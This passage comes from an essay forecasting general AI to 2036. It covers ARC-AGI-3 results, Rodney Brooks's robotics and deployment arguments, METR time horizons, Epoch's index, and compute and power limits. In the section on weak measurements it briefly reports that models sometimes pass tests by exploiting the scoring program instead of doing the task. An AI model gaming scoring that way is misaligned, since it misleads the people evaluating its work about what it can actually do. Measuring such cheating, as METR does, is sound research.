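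Astra also needed little experience. On the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, it made fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. This rules out blind trial and error within the game. Practice on similar games during training could still explain the low move count, because a model that has seen many mazes needs fewer moves to understand the next one. In Chollet's terms, the test is a good measure of the experience gained within a game, but it does not measure how much the priors contributed.

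People's advantage may also have been smaller than the original comparison suggested. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games in text, as closely as their spatial puzzles allowed, and people were no more efficient than the models on these versions. This suggests that part of the human lead at launch came from seeing the grid as a picture, though five games are a small sample.

Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the test set. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra was roughly twenty times as expensive as a person even on the cheaper harness. If computing costs keep falling fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that difference would disappear in a little over two years.

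On the Standard harness, Astra's highest reasoning setting was also the cheapest, at about half the cost of the "none" setting. If Astra's success came from using ever more computation, one would expect the highest setting to cost the most. More reasoning per move probably saved money by shortening the games.

Solving puzzles at low cost does not prove understanding either. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without any neural network that solves 13.33 per cent of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, so cheap search can solve part of that version.

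The models have therefore become much better at working out unfamiliar games of this general kind, and memory in the harness lets them use more of that ability. It is still uncertain how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games, and the Witness results give reason to expect less improvement on other kinds of games. To find out, researchers would have to test Astra and its predecessors, with the same harness, on games in a format that no developer had seen before training.

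### What ARC Prize predicted and what it concludes

In January 2026, before version 3 was released, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that AI would need new abilities to succeed at it, including exploration, planning, memory and finding its own goals. The launch paper then defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, across private games the system had not seen before. With the Provider Adapter, Astra met that standard on the games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

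The foundation had also guessed that AI would keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it solved. It now acknowledges that this is true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover only a narrow range of skills. Their rules do not change by chance, and every goal is fixed. The foundation first planned to keep harnesses off the official leaderboard but now reports both kinds of result. It still expects a future AGI to solve the games on the Standard harness, where even the November score was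 only slightly above 80%.

Chollet used to be much more pessimistic about language models. In a podcast interview a few months after he co-founded ARC Prize, he called them a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The launch paper, which he co-wrote, says reasoning models have real but limited adaptability. It argues that they can automate a field only when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers. Astra's success doesn't refute this, because the games signal when a level is complete and developers can make similar games to train on.

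ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which Case and Danger describe as the subject of ARC-AGI-4. Unlike the games, such a test would probably need human graders.

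## Rodney Brooks's argument from robotics and slow deployment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people wrongly infer a machine's general ability from its performance on a task, as they would a person's. For example, a person who worked out dozens of unfamiliar games at the first attempt, as GPT-6 Astra did, would probably learn a new job quickly too, but his argument is that this inference doesn't carry over to machines. He also argues that acting in cluttered physical surroundings is harder than it looks, and that technologies take decades to spread after they first work. Brooks headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until 2007 and founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He accepts that general intelligence is possible in principle, but in 2017 he thought it was much further off than many commentators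 believed.

### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee. Anyone who can say what the photograph shows can probably also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. We often judge people's competence from a single performance like this, and we are usually right. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer any questions. Brooks had already warned against judging AI systems this way in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015).

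His examples are out of date. Language models that accept images can now answer the questions about Frisbee. Models now write and repair large programs, whereas Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He pointed out that a small rule change would defeat the chess and Go programs of the time, but newer models cope with the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3.

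The warning still applies, because a good performance can suggest more competence than a model has. In METR's study, for example, maintainers often would not accept code that had passed the tests. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* suggests that this unevenness comes from limits built into networks that learn by imitating human language. People can also make the opposite mistake by seeing a model misread a clock and concluding that it can't do anything difficult. Brooks's point is a reason to ask follow-up questions, as he does with the Frisbee, but we can't use it to predict how a model will answer them.

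### Why hands are hard

Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. Then she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She can still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

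In 2025 the robot makers Figure and Tesla planned to teach humanoid robots to do manual jobs largely with videos of people at work. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data. A video of a woman lighting a match shows where her fingers go but not how hard they press. He argues that neural networks learned to handle speech, pictures and text so well partly because people already had ways to record and transmit them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and speech recognition built on that work. Nobody has an established way to record touch and play it back.

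He also thinks developers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a robot usually learns which action to take for each set of sensor readings. People seem instead to follow a plan, such as "get the match out, turn it round, strike it", and use touch to adjust each step. Brooks said in January 2026 that he was confident both objections would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of his suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

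The best reason to doubt Brooks is his own concession that language models became fluent without the direct experience of the world that researchers had long expected them to need. He calls the change "head spinning for most researchers, including me". Experts can evidently be wrong about what a network needs in order to learn something.

Better touch sensors are also arriving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand called Sharpa Wave with, according to its maker, more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks gives for a human fingertip. The maker says the hand can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, roughly the weight of half a gram. If these claims are right, Brooks's 2025 remark that nobody had built good enough touch sensing even in a laboratory may already be out of date. But sensors only make it possible to collect the data. Someone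 still has to record many hours of skilled work with them, and nobody yet knows how many hours are enough.

Results so far mostly support Brooks. In 2025 his colleague Benjie Holson estimated from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to within one to three centimetres. This is accurate enough for folding a towel but not for handling a match, which is about two millimetres thick. In January 2026 Brooks reported that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile, while jointed hands had improved very slowly. Some people in the industry agreed that expectations were too high. Brooks quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which the technology chief of Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to make a humanoid that "does useful work".

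Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He says investors have asked him why they should fund wheeled robots when humanoids will soon do everything. But he has also built and sold humanoids, and one good demonstration could disprove his claims about what they can't do.

### How fast technologies spread

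In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) separates four processes that people often confuse. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within months. Once a well-engineered product exists, software usually takes 20 years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use.

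His software example is Linux, an operating system whose development began in 1991. Computer science students knew about it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. A German team drove an autonomous van along a motorway in 1987, and Brooks first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymo taxis in 2012. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), he adds that some of his own research took thirty years to start becoming practical.

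Factories show why adoption is slow. In 1968 manufacturers began replacing banks of electrical relays with programmable controllers. When Brooks wrote in 2017, engineers were still programming the controllers in new factories as if they were relays. Changing the flow of information in a factory took weeks of study by consultants, followed by rewiring, and a clever new program does not remove that work.

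Robots also can't keep shrinking as computer chips did, because they have to lift real loads. Brooks thinks today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed amount of AI computing to fall by at least that much every year.

A reader asked Brooks whether generative AI might take ten years instead of twenty to fifty. He replied that everyone had thought the same about the technologies in his examples, and that only wishful thinking made this time look different. Past technologies are a sensible place to start, but he chose the examples himself and left out technologies that spread faster. He also did not address what might be different now, such as AI's ability to help install and adapt itself.

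Brooks has found one exception to slow hardware deployment. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and 536 times in the next eight. About half the launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, so the company did not have to wait for thousands of other businesses to change how they work. An AI company that uses its own models for research is in a similar position.

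Programming tools have also spread faster than the 20-year rule suggests, including at the company that He and colleagues studied. But Demirer and colleagues found a shortfall in finished software, which fits Brooks's view that economic effects take longer.

### The predictions of January 2018

Brooks explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he made his dated predictions to counter what he saw as hype. He used NET for "no earlier than" a given date, BY for things he expected by a certain year, and NIML, "not in my lifetime", for things he did not expect before 2050. The table lists some of his predictions about AI and robots, with his verdicts up to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026.

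| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
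| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, called early; no reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Undecided |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Undecided |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Undecided |

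Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that a system's days don't simply repeat, as he said they did for every AI system in 2018. This is close to the continual learning that current models lack. But he never set a test for the level of a mouse, and in 2018 he wrote that he would need another blog post to explain it. People could easily disagree in 2030 about whether a model with a good memory qualifies.

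### What the scores are worth

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so Brooks could score perfectly by choosing dates that are far too late. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 per cent. He counts this prediction as correct, although "not before 2060" would have been marked correct too, and he admits that 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic".

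Brooks does not always treat his "no earlier than" (NET) dates as lower bounds. He says that his dates for home robots are in danger because nobody has demonstrated one, but a long delay can't make "no earlier than 2030" wrong. His concern makes sense only if he expected the robots at around that time, and in that case a fair score should also count how late they are.

A NET date is more informative when other people expect the event much sooner. Brooks has collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars made up to 2017, mostly by company executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he says none of those has come true, even late. Although he chose which predictions to list, these failures are good evidence that he judged the difficulties better than many of the people selling the cars.

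Brooks can also be too hopeful when he predicts that something will happen by a certain date. He predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and said in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic. He also expected weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, which did not happen.

Brooks's success in predicting the "next big thing" is less impressive than it looks, because he says he had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neurosymbolic AI, the kind of hybrid that Marcus favours. He had also predicted something beyond deep learning, but language models are deep neural networks and, by his own account, are built on the same sort of network with many more layers. A strict judge might mark the prediction wrong, or at least undecided until the end of 2027.

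Some of his other remarks are not in the tables. *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (New Savanna, 2022) quotes his view that year that AI was "still back in phlogiston land", a reference to an abandoned theory of fire. ChatGPT appeared that November. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) reports that he warned in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might come soon. Nearly three years later, it had not come. Brooks has therefore been better at judging how slowly products spread than what research will produce next, and whether general intelligence arrives by 2036 depends mainly on the research.

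### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the hardest case for Brooks's argument. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still keeps the date, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. One evening in summer 2026, a Waymo car dropped him off away from his house even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

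But he applies a different rule to his prediction that fifty of the 100 largest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In July 2026 he decided to count services with remote staff, as long as nobody sits in the front of the car. This makes the prediction easier to disprove, so he is not protecting it. If he applied the same rule to his prediction for 2032, he could defend it only by pointing to where the cars stop. An independent judge would probably then call the 2032 prediction at least a partial failure.

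Brooks thinks the remote staff still matter because how often they have to intervene will decide whether the business makes money. The companies do not publish that rate, but he says it is believed to be once every few miles. If a car averages 15 miles an hour and needs help every five miles, it needs help every 20 minutes. At 30 seconds per request, one person can look after up to 40 such cars, but only two if every car needs help once a minute.

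On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that some replies were late, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Human help makes up for some of the cars' lack of competence, but it is least available when many cars meet the same unfamiliar problem.

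Waymo is growing quickly from a small base, by Brooks's figures. It served three US cities at the start of 2025 and five by the end, and Brooks believed it would meet its plan to reach ten in 2026. An August 2025 estimate put its fleet at 1,836 cars in the five cities, including 800 in San Francisco. A year later, Brooks wrote that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone, though some may not be in use. But Waymo cut back on freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and Brooks blames its cars for long traffic jams on 4 July.

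If the number of cities kept doubling every year from ten in 2026, it would pass fifty in 2029. The prediction for 2028 therefore looks safe, but only by a year or two. Amazon's Zoox was the only other company that Brooks counted as a real competitor in the US, and its service was much smaller.

Waymo also succeeded by a route that Brooks had not expected. In August 2018, in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that driverless cars would begin in special areas with different laws. In July 2026 he could find no city that had seriously considered this, except perhaps Singapore. The cars had instead learned to drive among people, which is harder. Cluttered surroundings can delay machines for decades and still be more manageable than an expert expected. Brooks still waited from 1987 to the 2020s for a driverless taxi, which supports his view that progress from demonstration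 to product is slow.

### His predictions to 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions that run to 1 January 2036. In one, about humanoid robots, he wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" and that without new mechanical designs, walking humanoids will be too dangerous for people to stand close to. A light robot does less harm if it falls on someone, but it can't support an elderly person getting out of bed.

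Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so this prediction needs a clearer test, such as an agreed set of household tasks. He expects many useful robots. He thinks successful "humanoids" will have wheels, special grippers or three arms, and that companies will still call them humanoids. A home full of specialised robots would be very useful to its owner, but it would be closer to a gradual broadening of AI than to general intelligence.

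Brooks predicts that useful language models will be able to explain which data led to an answer, and that other mechanisms will keep them "boxed in". He expects developers to compete over those mechanisms, most of which did not exist when he wrote, and gives Gemini's linked citations as an early example. Much of Claude Code's harness also fits his prediction. In January 2026 he went further, writing that boxing models in makes things better but more training does not necessarily do so. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen on an unchanged harness, which counts against that later claim.

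### Work that needs no body

Brooks's strongest evidence comes from robots and cars, and some of it has little to do with intellectual work, because writing a contract or proving a theorem doesn't require a sense of touch. His argument about missing data may carry over, however. Companies record emails and sales figures, but they often don't record why an experienced manager rejected a supplier or kept an unpopular plan. A model trained on these records would lack the reasons for the decisions, much as a robot trained on video lacks data on how hard the fingers press. But managers could supply the missing reasons in answer to a model's questions, and they can often explain a decision far more easily than how it feels to handle a match.

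Brooks has also applied his views to office work and science. In January 2025, in remarks quoted in a separate post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Those statements held up at least through 2026, but they are easy to defend, because AI can solve open problems in mathematics without replacing mathematicians. Brooks has also said that coding assistants have made real progress, though in a narrow field.

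How much weight Brooks's argument deserves depends on how the forecaster defines general intelligence. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, slow progress on robot hands would be a serious obstacle to reaching general intelligence by 2036. But a model could get full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ability profile without being able to light a match.

If Brooks is right that deployment is slow, most businesses in 2036 may still work much as they do now, even if a generally intelligent system exists. Employment and productivity figures from that year would then be poor evidence of what the best AI can do, and researchers would have to test the systems directly.

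## Extending measured trends to 2036

Some forecasts extend the results of tests that researchers have run on leading AI systems for several years. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By early 2026 this length was doubling every few months. At that pace, systems could finish a work-year of programming after two or three more years, but extending the trend for ten years gives task lengths too large to interpret.

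### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, partly because agents struggle to carry out long sequences of steps. Human working time therefore puts a quick file search and a day of debugging on the same scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 gives two hours. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of success against length. One way to write that curve is

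p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task, and would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

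The curve averages over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When it fails at a task, therefore, running it again often won't help.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Each task must be a single piece of work, so writing separate descriptions of 1,000 pans would count as a short task done 1,000 times. The people METR timed had little background on each task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by a new employee. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

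### How fast the horizon has grown

The table uses figures from Wikiwand and tdo. For Claude Mythos Preview, the lower bound comes from METR and the 80 per cent horizon from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR moved from version 1.0 of its tests to version 1.1 in January 2026, so the rows are not all strictly comparable.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Version |
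|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | under 1 second | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | 1.1 |

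Estimates of this series' doubling time differ mostly because they are fitted to different years. METR's original estimate of about seven months used models released from 2019 to March 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) then released version 1.1, with more tasks, on which the horizon doubled every 89 days among models since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series. The commonly used figure of about four months comes from later estimates, including the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate of 4.2 months, which used the 80 per cent horizon.

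METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and reduced that of Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. It hardly affects the doubling time, because lowering the last value by 20 per cent removes only a third of a doubling from the roughly eight that occurred between early 2024 and early 2026.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found that the doubling time is less uncertain than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts or none. Allowing for this and other problems changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth from one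 model to the next stays the same. But if METR's better contractors tended to do the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for the other contractors, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

A doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 89-day trend begins in this easier range, since Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of four minutes in March 2024. But growth did not slow beyond that range. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025 under Version 1.1, and METR's lower bound for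 Mythos Preview was 16 hours in March 2026, which is at least 2.2 doublings in seven months.

METR's latest update came out on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

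### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months. The time needed to reach a target is d times the number of doublings, log₂(target/H₀). The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Target | Doublings | d = 89 days | d = 4 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
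| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months (January 2027) | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months (November 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

For the next few years, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast by anywhere from a few months to three years, but over ten years it can change the projected horizon by a factor of millions. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would double 30 times by March 2036 and reach about 8.6 million work-years. It would reach about 1,200 work-years if it doubles every seven months, and about 18 billion if it doubles every 89 days.

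No one could time a task as long as any of these figures. Projects of a million work-years exist only as the combined work of many people, and METR excludes work that divides easily into independent pieces. If a system could finish any well-specified task that a person could, however long, its horizon would have no limit. Steady improvement could therefore bend the curve upwards well before 2036, and the horizon would stop being a useful measure.

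The curve could also flatten without much warning. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowing, but adds that the early part of one looks exponential. If the time horizon started at 16 hours, initially doubled every four months, and leveled off at 1,000 hours, it would be 115 hours after a year, compared with 128 on a pure exponential. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. After two years, the horizon would be 510 hours instead of 1,024.

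Even a correct extrapolation would not choose between the possible outcomes for 2036, because METR's automatically scored tasks are well-specified.

### Weak points in the measurements

METR started running out of long tasks as models improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and METR cautions on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Once a model solves nearly everything shorter than that, few tasks remain to determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent. If a test had only ten tasks longer than 16 hours, one faulty task would move the success rate on them by ten percentage points. The table above starts right at this 16-hour limit.

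The 80 per cent horizon is often closer to what an employer cares about than the 50 per cent horizon, but it is much shorter. For Opus 4.6 before the correction, it was about a fourteenth as long. METR says the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so requiring an 80 per cent success rate mainly delays when models reach a given task length. A fourteenfold difference is 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months at d = 4.

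Cheating can matter even more. A model sometimes passes a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR searches its records for such attempts. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored these attempts. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at d = 4.

The tasks also do not represent ordinary work. METR chose tasks that a program could score, and says it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Naam argues that the series is therefore badly misleading about real work. He calculates that in 2026 AI was 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

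Part of that difference comes from whose working time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a field may need as little as a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer needs. If the full factor of ten applies, a 33-fold difference shrinks to about threefold. Whether the difference is growing matters more for 2036. A constant 33-fold difference is five doublings, which would delay progress on real work by 20 months at d = 4 without changing the growth rate.

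Naam thinks it is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. The company's results on longer tasks look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23 per cent success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. But the set of tasks was not fixed, and researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents. The two findings are compatible if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones.

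### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids depending on one set of tasks. It combines scores from many benchmarks, using a formula that psychologists developed for comparing people who took different exams. In simplified form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test if enough other models link them.

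The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since 2024 it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so points are not percentages of human ability, and no score is defined as general intelligence.

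Naam reports that, among models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon went with a gain of about five points on the index. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees with METR's trend but doesn't confirm it independently, because the five-point rule comes from METR's data. The same progress can therefore look linear on the index and exponential when measured by time horizon.

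Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike a thermometer, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. A model with a higher index is probably better, but the step from 150 to 160 need not be as large an improvement as the step from 130 to 140. If he is right, we can't tell from steady growth in the index whether AI itself is improving at a steady rate.

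If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, it will reach about 317 in 2036. That score has no definite meaning yet, because measuring it would require benchmarks hard enough that such a system sometimes fails them. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody has built benchmarks hard enough for the AI of 2027, let alone 2035.

### Computing power, money and electricity

A longer forecast needs a reason to think the causes of the trend will continue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider trends in computing among the more informative inputs, because they follow from hardware costs and investors risking their own money. By contrast, leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, as models approach the top score.

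Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends. Better hardware has increased computing per dollar about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and perhaps six recently, mostly through many small improvements. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold in three years and 10 billion-fold in ten.

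Spending on computing hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade. If the industry spends $500 billion in 2026, annual spending at that growth rate would reach about $122 trillion in 2032, roughly what the whole world now produces in a year. The growth has to slow before then, even if AI turns out to be very profitable.

Electricity supply sets a similar limit. If computing per watt improves 1.5 times a year, the same rate as computing per dollar, power demand also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. A company with a one-gigawatt data centre would need nearly 100 gigawatts after five years, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, so money alone can't end a shortage quickly.

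If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving, effective compute would rise about 4.5 times a year instead of 11. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in effective compute gave three doublings of the time horizon, the doubling time would lengthen from about four months to about six. The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips.

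Genewein and colleagues think companies might overcome a shortage of good text by training models on data the models generate in simulations and in the real world. This is easiest where a program can check the results, so a shortage of human examples may slow mathematics and programming less than teaching or managing several pans on a stove.

### Whether progress will slow before 2030

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect a slowdown around then. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes part of this speed to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which began as a small share of training.

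That boost is temporary because reinforcement learning eventually takes up most of the computing budget. Suppose a developer spends 99 units of computing on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning tenfold, to 10 units, increases the total from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase brings the total to 199, which is still feasible, but a third brings it to 1,099, more than five times as much. From then on, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning requires almost a tenfold increase in the whole budget. That takes about 20 months if training compute grows fourfold a year.

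This argument makes a strong case that one source of growth will slow, but a weaker case that total growth will. Developers may find more efficient ways to use reinforcement learning, or another cheap way to improve models, as they did when pretraining alone seemed to be giving smaller gains. The post expected the slower pace to begin in 2026 or 2027, but there was no clear sign of it by November 2026. The best score on Epoch's index was still rising at about its earlier rate, and METR still saw exponential growth on some tasks.

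METR also looked for obstacles inside Anthropic, where it worked from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR said that its view had changed several times and that it was not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if there are no serious obstacles in those 12 months, progress could still slow in 2028 or 2030, when limits on money and power are more likely to apply.

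AI that speeds up its own development could offset some of these limits, though it would still need chips and electricity. Without that speedup, progress still seems likely to slow after about 2030, as Benjamin Todd expected in 2025.

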